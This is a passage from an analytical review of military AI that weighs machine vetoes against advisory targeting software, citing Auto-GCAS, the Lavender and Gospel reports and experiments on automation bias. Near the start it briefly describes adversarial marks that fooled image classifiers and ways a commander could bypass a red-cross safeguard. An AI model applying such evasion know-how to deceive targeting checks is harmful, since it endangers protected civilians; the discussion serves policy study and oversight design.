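That exception is meant for known fakes, but a commander who wanted to destroy a real ambulance could also use it by declaring the ambulance's cross fake before the strike. The minimally just weapon therefore guards against a commander's mistakes much better than against deliberate crimes. Galliott and Scholz want a log of the weapon's action for later review. To catch a deliberate crime, an investigator would also need to know who declared the cross fake and on what evidence.

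The same exception has to cover gaps in the rule itself. An ambulance can lose its protection if its crew misuses it, and camera images of its roof cannot show whether that has happened. Galliott and Scholz avoid the hardest legal question, proportionality, but even the rule "do not hit an ambulance" has an exception that people must judge.

An enemy might also fool the machine with marks that people do not notice. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment where marks resembling wear and tear made image software classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in every trial. A second group tested software that first had to find the sign in the scene, and that software recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz doubt that one trick could work at every range, angle and light level, but they call for more research. They also suggest publishing the code and training images so that everyone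 can test and harden them, although this would also let enemies practise on a copy.

### Orders fixed in advance

Devitt argues that a machine with a veto can enforce the commander's own rules. Before a mission, the commander writes an advance control directive, a document that sets out what an autonomous system may do while people cannot intervene. They may have lost contact with the system, or events may be moving too fast for them to follow or too slowly to hold their attention, as on a long undersea patrol.

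The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, technical specialists and simulation experts. In simulations, they slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that people can think about each decision. The directive states the permitted missions and their limits, the legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The system records its actions and hands over the record when communications return.

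Devitt wrote this for periods without human control, not for disputes with a commander who is present. It becomes a veto if the machine follows the directive over a new order that contradicts it. A directive the commander gave at a desk a week earlier would then override the order the same commander gives at 58 seconds.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, gives a reason to trust decisions made in advance in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van will either stop too many harmless vans or miss a dangerous one. Santoro thinks commanders should settle that trade-off beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, and considers a tired operator with seconds to decide the least reliable person to correct the machine. Critics reply that battle is too unpredictable for fixed rules, but Santoro responds that a surprise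 will confuse the operator as well.

However, Santoro compares the system with an operator who has no more information than it does. A commander who can ask a patrol what it sees often has more, and the person who wrote the directive had never seen the road. The idea of such directives comes from medicine, where patients write them for treatment they may later be too ill to discuss. Devitt acknowledges "a wealth of evidence" that these medical directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because illness changes so quickly. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led British forces to disaster.

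More recently, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would turn advance orders into code that the machine enforces. A defence organisation registers each autonomous system in its own name and records the officer accountable for it. Planners then pair paragraphs of the mission order with rules that software can check. A component called the legal interlock tests each act against those rules before the system carries it out, and allows it, denies it or refers it to a named commander. The rules are loaded on board before launch, so the checks still run when the communications link fails. The system's authority lapses at the plan's limits on area and time.

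For some kinds of attack, planners can require agreement from several officers. Each officer has a separately run interlock, which contributes part of a digital credential if its rules allow the attack. The weapon may fire only when enough parts are joined. The officers mostly consent beforehand, through the rules in their interlocks, so they need not all be awake when the attack happens.

This arrangement protects better against deliberate crime than a rule that one commander can switch off. If a commander declared a genuine red cross fake, the other officers' rules would also have to accept that declaration. The arrangement would not stop a group of officers who agreed with one another, and it could fail when communications are degraded. If the other interlocks are at headquarters and the enemy jams the link, the weapon cannot collect their parts of the credential and so cannot fire.

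AULA also needs clear law to put into its rules. Blycha and colleagues found no public evidence that the Pentagon had updated Directive 3000.09, as the June memorandum required. Legislators are still considering bills that would require a system to stop outside set limits. Blycha and colleagues use a search-and-rescue drone in the mountains as their worked example, and leave empirical testing for the future and lethal autonomous weapons for a second paper.

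### A machine that takes the controls

Fighter pilots already fly with a system that can override them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to pilots flying undamaged aircraft into the ground.

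Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) describe how the system triggers in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*. The system locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects its path, and compares that path with a profile it builds of the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.

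Engineers took years to get the timing right. They had pilots fly towards the ground, pull up when they felt they had to, and rate their anxiety. They found that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it was forceful and began no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could avoid hitting the ground. Pilots considered earlier recoveries a nuisance.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) lists the three principles of Auto-GCAS's designers in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision came last even though it was the system's purpose. Pilots can also turn the system off, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) lists the pilot's ability to intervene among the basic requirements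 for a recovery. A conscious pilot therefore has final authority over the system.

Popular Science reports that automatic ground collision avoidance software saved two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, it took over at about 2,600 feet. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, while manufacturer Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the current totals may be higher.

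A count of saves leaves out the times the system pulled up unnecessarily. The clearest evidence on these unwanted activations comes from the system's design work and the pilots who tested it. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system earned their trust mostly by avoiding false alarms. Niedober and colleagues report that when researchers gave test pilots a ten-level scale of automation, 65 per cent chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human.

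The earlier systems only warned. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) wrote that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or turned the equipment off because so many were false. Niedober and colleagues report that a Pentagon study in 2005 and 2006 found no change in the rate of such crashes despite numerous ground-warning systems. They also credit terrain warnings with significantly reducing these accidents in aviation more widely, so warnings can work. But an unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and a disoriented pilot may respond wrongly.

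Auto-GCAS is the best practical evidence that a machine that intervenes can succeed where one that warns has failed, but it supports a targeting veto much less directly. A commander who dismisses a warning about an ambulance is usually conscious and may have a reason. Auto-GCAS also does what the pilot wants, since no pilot wants to hit the ground, whereas a targeting veto may block what the commander wants.

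Avoiding the ground is also an easier technical problem than identifying a target. Terrain is mapped and doesn't move, so software can calculate the last safe moment to pull up, to within a second or so, from the aircraft's speed and turning ability. It has no comparable way to determine whether a muddy truck is an ambulance, and an enemy can repaint a truck to deceive it. A mistaken pull-up usually delays the pilot by a few seconds and causes some annoyance, while a mistaken refusal can leave a patrol without support.

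Two lessons do carry over. The first is to intervene as late as possible, which for a missile would mean checking the target again in flight and turning away only near the end. The second is that people may trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe Auto-GCAS will always save them may fly more aggressively, and commanders who expect software to detect every ambulance might check less carefully.

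A protected building on a map is the closest match to terrain. A hospital doesn't move, so planners can store its coordinates before a mission and have the weapon avoid them, as Galliott and Scholz suggest. The weapon would not need a camera to recognise anything in the last few seconds. Someone would still have to keep the map up to date, and a person would have to decide what to do if the enemy started firing from the roof.

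## The case that advisory status does not keep humans in control

Some critics, mostly lawyers, humanitarian organisations and AI researchers, fear that commanders will seldom disagree with an advisory system because they will have too little time and information to form a separate view. They argue that software that cannot fire a weapon or block an order can still determine most of the outcome before a person decides anything.

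### How advice can settle a decision

In the convoy example, the commander was free to refuse, but the software had selected the four vehicles and set the countdown. Geairon (2026) argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that decision-support systems leave the law on attacks unchanged but affect how commanders apply it, because they shape what a commander can anticipate, compare and justify beforehand. For example, a commander is unlikely to weigh the risk to a water plant if the software doesn't display it.

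The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process. Suppose one program identifies a phone, a second links the phone to a person, and a third links the person to a house. The officer who approves a strike on the house may see only the last result. The ICRC also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It considers this bias especially strong under pressure. Experiments can measure the bias, but the critics' argument doesn't depend entirely on it, because even a sceptical officer needs time to check.

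Proposing more targets can leave human reviewers less time to check each one. Suppose ten reviewers work eight-hour shifts, giving them 80 hours a day between them. If software proposes 100 targets a day, they can spend 48 minutes on each. At 1,000 a day they have just under five minutes for each, and at 10,000 they have 29 seconds. The software has no power over anyone and cannot force the reviewers to clear the list, so the time per target falls only if their superiors expect them to keep up.

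Officials often promise a "human in the loop", but the phrase can describe 29 seconds of human involvement as well as 48 minutes. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, objects in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that it sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement and ignores the people who shaped the process earlier. DiNapoli adds that whether someone is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop is driving the car, but only supervises it if the loop is controlling the speed.

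### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accounts of such a process come from Israel's war in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and been directly involved with AI-generated targets. They described Lavender, a program that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as potential bombing targets. At one stage it listed as many as 37,000 people.

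According to these officers, the army gave sweeping approval early in the war for using Lavender's lists, without requiring officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the program had chosen someone. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was male. Abraham reports that the army gave this approval knowing that the program made errors in about 10 per cent of cases.

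The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and facilities to bomb. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* cites an earlier +972 report that the system generates targets "almost automatically". On these accounts, both systems were advisory in that they recommended targets and people authorised the strikes.

Officers reportedly checked only that Lavender's targets were male. One officer, whom Common Dreams quotes as "B.", said that most mistakes arose when a suspect had given a phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man". The check would have missed these mistakes because all of these people are male.

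Spending twenty seconds on each of 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Spending twenty minutes on each would take more than 1,500 shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 names were there by mistake. The list was of potential targets, so these figures do not show how many strikes or deaths followed.

The Israeli military disputes the account. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described its information systems as "merely tools for analysts" (The Washington Times, 2024). In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". Four days after the first reports, a military spokesman defended the use of Lavender to collect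 and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets before operations (UPI, 2024).

Both sides therefore agree that Lavender existed and that analysts used it on information about suspected militants, but they disagree about how much the analysts checked. Calling the software a tool for analysts does not rebut the officers' account that people approved the targets in seconds.

Later work supports parts of the officers' account. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports without access to the military's systems. The officers remain the only source for the 20-second and 10 per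 cent figures.

The Guardian published similar testimony on the same day in *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), including an officer's remark that a human reviewer had "zero added-value". This is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024). An event log showing when officers opened and approved each recommendation could settle much of the dispute.

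### Why the label can lighten review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to check that new weapons, means and methods of warfare comply with the law. Software that proposes targets does not clearly fit any of these categories. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap in target development, the work of finding and assessing possible targets before an attack. Software that its supplier calls advisory may therefore face fewer checks than a ship's automatic missile defence, even if it has far more influence over who dies.

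Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that systems that advise commanders may shape lethal decisions and still fall outside strict definitions of autonomous weapons. They would give closer scrutiny to any system that meets two criteria, whatever its label. The system must need machine learning to work and carry the associated risks, such as failing in unfamiliar terrain, and the machine learning must contribute to decisions or advice on lethal force, with or without human oversight. They cite Lavender as an example, and the convoy software would probably qualify too. A program that only looks for red crosses might also qualify, and the extra scrutiny would then slow down a tool for protecting civilians.

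The ICRC thinks existing law closes part of the gap. It reads Article 36 as covering decision-support software that is part of how forces use a weapon, and recommends, as good practice, reviewing other software that informs decisions on force or detention. It wants reviewers to consider how people behave when using the software, including automation bias, and to repeat the review when the software or its use changes.

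Assaad and Dorsey (2025) write in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that Lavender and the Gospel, the systems used in Gaza, could in principle satisfy the formal criteria of an Article 36 legal review, because the main difficulty lay in how the military used them and in the speed and volume of the targets they produced. A reviewer who tested Lavender before the war could have measured its error rate without learning that an officer would later spend 20 seconds on each name.

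Uses also change after approval. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a fresh review. They give the example of Project Maven, an American program that began as a tool for analysing video. Its operators experimented with it, and the military later repurposed it for targeting.

### The moral crumple zone

A person whose approval is a formality can still be blamed for the result. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that folds in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

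Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Early press coverage blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

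Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the people who designed the control room escaped blame, as did the managers who kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. A commander who approves a bad strike after 20 seconds may likewise deserve some blame, but so may whoever expected an approval every 20 seconds.

An event log could make this imbalance worse, although Elish does not discuss logs. The log in the convoy example includes the commander's name, but not the names of the people who designed the countdown or kept the warning from the weapon operator. An army or its supplier could use the log to show that the system had worked and one officer had ignored it. A supplier might prefer software that warns too often, since every warning shifts some responsibility to the commander.

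Whether an investigator looks beyond the individual officer depends on how much of the log they read. One entry showing a 20-second approval counts against one officer. Thousands of 20-second approvals from dozens of officers suggest an instruction or a quota, which gives the investigator a reason to question the headquarters. An institution that controls the log can release the single entry and keep the rest secret.

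Khachatryan's *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* proposes a broader record that would identify the people or teams responsible for each stage of a system's life, from data collection and training to use in the field. After a bad recommendation, an investigator could then find out who accepted the training data as well as which officer followed the recommendation.

### Limits on tempo, volume and targets

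The remedies address different parts of the problem. The table shows how each would affect a process like the one the Israeli officers described.

| Remedy | What changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum review time | Nobody can approve a target in 20 seconds | Reviewers may wait without checking |
| Cap on targets per reviewer | Fewer targets, with more time for each | The software's ranking matters more |
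| Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | Nothing, while a person approves each strike | The quality of that approval |
| Meaningful human control | Reviewers need the time, information and authority to judge | How to measure whether they have them |
| Halt to AI target recommendations | The process stops | How to keep any benefits for civilians |

The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which means intentionally slowing down at certain points in planning so that people have time to deliberate, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. A fixed minimum would be easier to audit, but if the software enforced it by holding the order, the system would no longer be advisory-only. In the convoy example, the commander opened the recommendation at 12 seconds. With a 60-second minimum, the order would have gone out at 72 seconds, the operator's last chance to fire. The operator took eight seconds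 to act on the real order, so the shot would have come too late.

An army could avoid this conflict by setting the minimum decision time in its standing orders and having auditors check the log for breaches. The software would still let a hasty order through, but the commander would have to explain the haste. The standing orders could also make an exception for troops under fire. Planners who have days to consider a house as a target would have little need for that exception.

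The ICRC also proposes a limit on volume, but it would apply to the number of engagements each autonomous weapon can undertake. A similar limit for human reviewers might allow each 20 targets in an eight-hour shift, or 24 minutes per target. A list of 37,000 names would then take 1,850 shifts. Reviewers could not reach every name quickly, so whom they considered would depend largely on the order of the list, which the software would probably set. Although a cap gives people more control over each target, it therefore reduces their control over which targets they see.

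The ICRC wants to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, meaning those that target people directly. It argues that machines will struggle to recognise signs of surrender, injury or participation in fighting, because these depend heavily on context and can change quickly. It also objects on ethical grounds to reducing people to data points. It cites landmines as evidence that forces overwhelmingly use anti-personnel weapons unlawfully, even where lawful use is possible in theory. The ICRC has sought binding rules since 2021, and on 3 December 2026 it renewed its call for a ban in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026). It regretted that a treaty conference two weeks earlier had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

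That ban would not have applied to Lavender. The ICRC does not class software that feeds a weapon as an autonomous weapon if a human makes the decision. But it says decision-support systems must never supply target profiles or recommendations directly to autonomous weapons that attack people. By the Israeli officers' account, only about 20 seconds of human attention kept the process outside the ban.

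Meaningful human control requires that a person have real influence over the use of force, not just a place in the procedure. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt it as the standard for AI used in developing, selecting and engaging targets, and to secure it at several stages, from software design to use. He thinks the department already applies such a standard in a disjointed form. Simmons-Edler and colleagues are less satisfied with the principle because they think it lacks the technical grounding to deal with software that is opaque, changes over time or fails in unfamiliar conditions.

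Several of the ICRC's 16 preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems would help specify what the principle requires. Interfaces should let users challenge an output and should not overwhelm them with information. Users must check the output against all other reasonably available sources and never rely on it alone. After operations, reviewers should examine both how accurate the software was and how people responded to it, and forces should be able to suspend a system until they have fixed its faults. An auditor could test much of this. For instance, if a log showed that officers had opened no other intelligence before approving a target, the auditor would have reason to ask what they had relied on.

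In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, written for the advocacy group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes (2026) want states to stop using AI as a basis for target recommendations until international rules are in place. The rules they seek would prevent AI from being the primary basis for life-and-death decisions, let people refuse to have their personal data fed into targeting systems, and make states disclose which targeting functions they use and what harm results. A halt would remove the problem of hurried approval, but only for states that observed it.

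### Whether better recommendations spare civilians

Defenders of decision-support software reply that it can also prevent civilian deaths. The ICRC accepts that it might. Some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack, and software could also gather public information about where civilians are or help planners choose a less destructive weapon. The ICRC suggests designing tools specifically to track civilian populations or recognise protective emblems. The ambulance warning in the convoy example is such a tool.

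Guyot and Moyes answer that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm already visible in real wars, where they see more attacks and little human evaluation. Assaad and Dorsey think that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes, but they find that recent practice contradicts proponents' claims. The disagreement is partly about which software to judge, since the term "decision-support system" covers both a program that finds ambulances and one that lists suspected militants.

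Neither side has strong evidence about the software's net effect. The case for the software rests mostly on plausible ways it could help, and an army's use of casualty estimates does not show how many lives the estimates saved. The critics have evidence from the war in Gaza, but it relies heavily on anonymous officers and does not isolate the software's effect. The same officers described a permissive policy on civilian casualties, under which many civilians could have died even if people had compiled the target lists by hand.

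The ICRC argues that decision-support software cannot make an unlawful targeting policy lawful and will probably spread the policy's effects faster and more widely. If so, Lavender may have done most of its harm by supplying a permissive policy with more targets. A fair test would compare strikes under the same rules with and without the software. It would count total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike, because a tool that halved the deaths in each strike but tripled the number of strikes would kill 50% more civilians.

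## Whether commanders weigh machine advice under time pressure

Commanders who are free to ignore a machine may dismiss correct warnings, which worries supporters of a machine veto, or approve whatever the software proposes, which worries critics of advisory systems. A measure that reduces one error can increase the other.

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice from a machine, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Both have contributed to disasters, including the Patriot missile accidents of 2003 and the downing of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. If the third vehicle in the convoy example was an ambulance, the commander made both errors within a minute by following the recommendation to strike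 and dismissing the warning.

### Following wrong advice

Much of the evidence comes from a single task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants learned three features to look for, practised on five aircraft and then had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten more, which were partly hidden. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave a second opinion, which was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer, and did so 23 per cent of the time.

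Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also identified an average of only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses little by accepting another opinion. The 23 per cent is therefore a better measure of how readily people defer than of how much harm deferring does.

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study, using the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures appear to include rounds in which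 the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the paper estimates rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The participants were cadets rather than commanders. They volunteered for a small course bonus, and no lives were at stake. Still, the experiment comes close to what the critics worry about, and most of the cadets resisted wrong advice that they could check.

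Far more people deferred to the machine in the two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The experiments tested 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online, none recruited as soldiers. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second apiece, each marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random, and the participant could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

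When the robot disagreed, participants reversed 58.3 per cent of their identifications in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. A humanlike manner made little difference, since participants still changed 65.1 per cent of their answers when the machine's advice appeared in a text box.

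Participants could look at the last image for as long as they wanted, so time pressure does not explain this result. Looking longer could not help, though, because the symbol was no longer on the screen. They had only an uncertain memory of it to weigh against the robot's opinion, and nobody told them how often the robot was wrong. West Point cadets, by contrast, could compare the aircraft with a guide.

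People therefore seem to defer most when they have no way to check. Comparing two experiments cannot prove this, but the patterns within each study are consistent with it. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory experiment, participants who deferred had rated their confidence at about 49 out of 100 beforehand, compared with 66 for those who did not. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who had failed every practice round changed their answer after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had passed every round. A commander who is looking at a muddy roof and has no time for a second camera pass is in much the same position as the participants trying to remember a symbol.

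Advice can also change moral judgements that more information could not settle. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. The cadets then used a five-point scale to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths at the civilians' expense, 30 of the 62 changed their answers, and the proportion was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

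No group answered the question repeatedly without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. But if the latest recommendation influences people that much, it may matter whether a commander sees the warning before or after the proposal to strike. Tossell and colleagues always gave the two recommendations in the same order, so they could not test this.

### Dismissing right advice

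Research with Israeli military personnel deserves the most weight because it has the largest military sample and imitates a targeting system in use. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, presents two experiments with a close replica of that system. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 people took part. The researchers found algorithm aversion instead of the automation bias many had feared, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage.

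Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations and mentions no time limit on the decisions.

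This result counts against the claim that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes, but it is less reassuring for supporters of machine warnings. A commander who distrusts software will approve fewer of its proposed strikes, which may spare civilians, but might also dismiss its warning about an ambulance. The Israeli participants were judging information in favour of a strike, so caution towards the machine and caution about killing were both reasons to hold back. When the machine warns against a strike, caution about killing is still a reason to hold back, but distrust of the machine becomes a reason to go ahead.

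Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were more willing to reverse an "enemy" identification than a "civilian" one when the robot disagreed. Reluctance to kill may therefore make people more likely to heed warnings than recommendations to strike, at least when those people are civilians in a simulation.

Aversion to machine advice may also be too weak to offset the number of targets software can produce. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. That comes to 18,250 a year, so commanders who rejected nine out of ten would still approve 1,825.

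Kahn and colleagues tried to measure directly how often people reject correct advice. They report rates of 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians in the easier rounds, and conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice. However, these figures seem to include people who kept an answer because it was already correct. The cadets played about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets times five rounds times a four-ninths chance of getting such advice). The cadet figure is based on 516 rounds, so it can hardly be limited to those in which the cadet and the AI disagreed.

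If the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, cadets kept their answer in 229 of those 258 rounds and switched to the right one in 29. They had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. At that rate, about 199 of the 229 answers they kept were already right, so they rejected about 30 corrections and accepted 29. By this rough estimate, the cadets rejected about half of the corrections they needed, or more than half if they were less accurate when timed.

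Australian officer cadets also made little use of machine help. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which 81 cadets controlled a simulated remote gun. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. In some clips, labels like those from image-recognition software named what was on the screen, sometimes wrongly. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

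In one series of clips, the cadets did much worse when the approaching person carried a camera than when the person carried a rifle. A wrong decision in a camera clip means shooting someone harmless, so a correct label could have helped most there. Dobos and colleagues estimated the labels' effect across both kinds of clip combined, and with 81 participants they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The labels also named only things the cadets could see for themselves. A warning based on a second sensor, or on a list of hospital vehicles, would give a commander new information.

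### What shifts each error

The West Point cadets were better than the civilians at resisting wrong advice, but not noticeably better at accepting right advice. Training is the most hopeful explanation for these results, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the test three years later, after chatbots had become familiar.

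People who know a little about AI may handle its advice worse than people who know nothing about it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answers after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures include both good and bad changes, but they are a reason to test people after a short AI course instead of assuming that it helped.

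Telling people that a system makes mistakes has no consistent effect. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been told in the instructions that labels could be wrong. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' study gave participants much the same warning, but they followed its advice anyway. The cadets could see the rifle or camera for themselves, which may explain the difference.

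There is less evidence on time pressure and workload than the debate suggests. Horowitz and Kahn found more switching in harder rounds, but difficulty depended on both the seconds allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time alone is unknown. The time limit also applied to identifying the aircraft, which is different from limiting the time to weigh advice. No participant in the aircraft or gunner studies had to answer a radio, consult a staff or work the twelfth hour of a shift.

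Time pressure could in principle worsen both errors, because checking a recommendation or a warning takes time. A hurried person is likely to continue with whatever is already under way. In the convoy example, the strike was already under way, so haste favoured following the recommendation and dismissing the warning. If the software had displayed the warning first and the recommendation half a minute later, haste might have favoured holding fire.

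Statements about a system's reliability also affect how often people reject good advice and accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues told cadets that an adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. Cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers for the well-tested adviser and 4.6 per cent for the other. Cadets could not tell from either description whether a particular piece of advice was right, so a general assurance of quality can make people accept more bad advice as well as more good advice.

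A confidence score attached to each warning could do better, if warnings with higher scores are right more often. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, describes a scenario in which a commander has 90 seconds to approve a strike. It proposes that the operator read out the system's confidence score, the model's name and the data source, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. This would make a score of 35 per cent harder to overlook, but it would not help the commander judge what that score means. The article gives no test results.

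Explanations may be more useful than scores. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information closed the gap between software and human officers, and *Black Box Warfare* links explanations to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An image of the suspected red cross probably helps a commander more than a paragraph about how the software found it.

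Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive advice, or giving advice only on request. Thinking first does not guarantee independent judgment, because participants in their study had committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Giving advice only on request suits recommendations better than warnings, since a commander who does not suspect an ambulance has no reason to ask about one.

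Orders may outweigh all of these factors. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies, the error comes from the organisation rather than an individual's bias. A soldier who is wary of algorithms in an experiment may still approve targets quickly when a superior expects it. The Israeli experiments are therefore compatible with the officers' account of Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong.

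### A thousand strikes

This illustration assumes more mistakes and more false alarms than the earlier example of 1,000 orders. Commanders propose 1,000 strikes, of which 20 are mistaken, meaning that a commander who knew the facts would not order them. The system flags 90 per cent of the mistaken strikes (18) and 10 per cent of the 980 sound ones (98). Of these 116 flags, 18 are right.

| What happens to the flags | Mistaken strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped | Mistaken strikes that go ahead | Dismissed warnings |
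|---|---|---|---|---|
| A veto blocks every flagged strike | 18 | 98 | 2 | 0 |
| Commanders heed half of each kind | 9 | 49 | 11 | 58 |
| Discerning commanders heed 15 right and 20 wrong flags | 15 | 20 | 5 | 81 |
| Commanders heed every flag | 18 | 98 | 2 | 0 |

The veto stops 9 more mistaken strikes than commanders who heed half the flags do, but it also stops 49 more sound ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the sound strikes were meant to achieve.

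Commanders who heed half of each kind of warning contribute no judgement, since tossing a coin would give the same result. They stop half as many mistaken strikes as the veto and lose half as many sound ones, so they still lose 5.4 sound strikes for each mistaken one stopped. The discerning commanders in the third row stop three fewer mistaken strikes than the veto but save 78 sound ones. The experiments do not show that real commanders can do this well, although Holbrook and colleagues' participants were more likely to give way when their first answer had been wrong.

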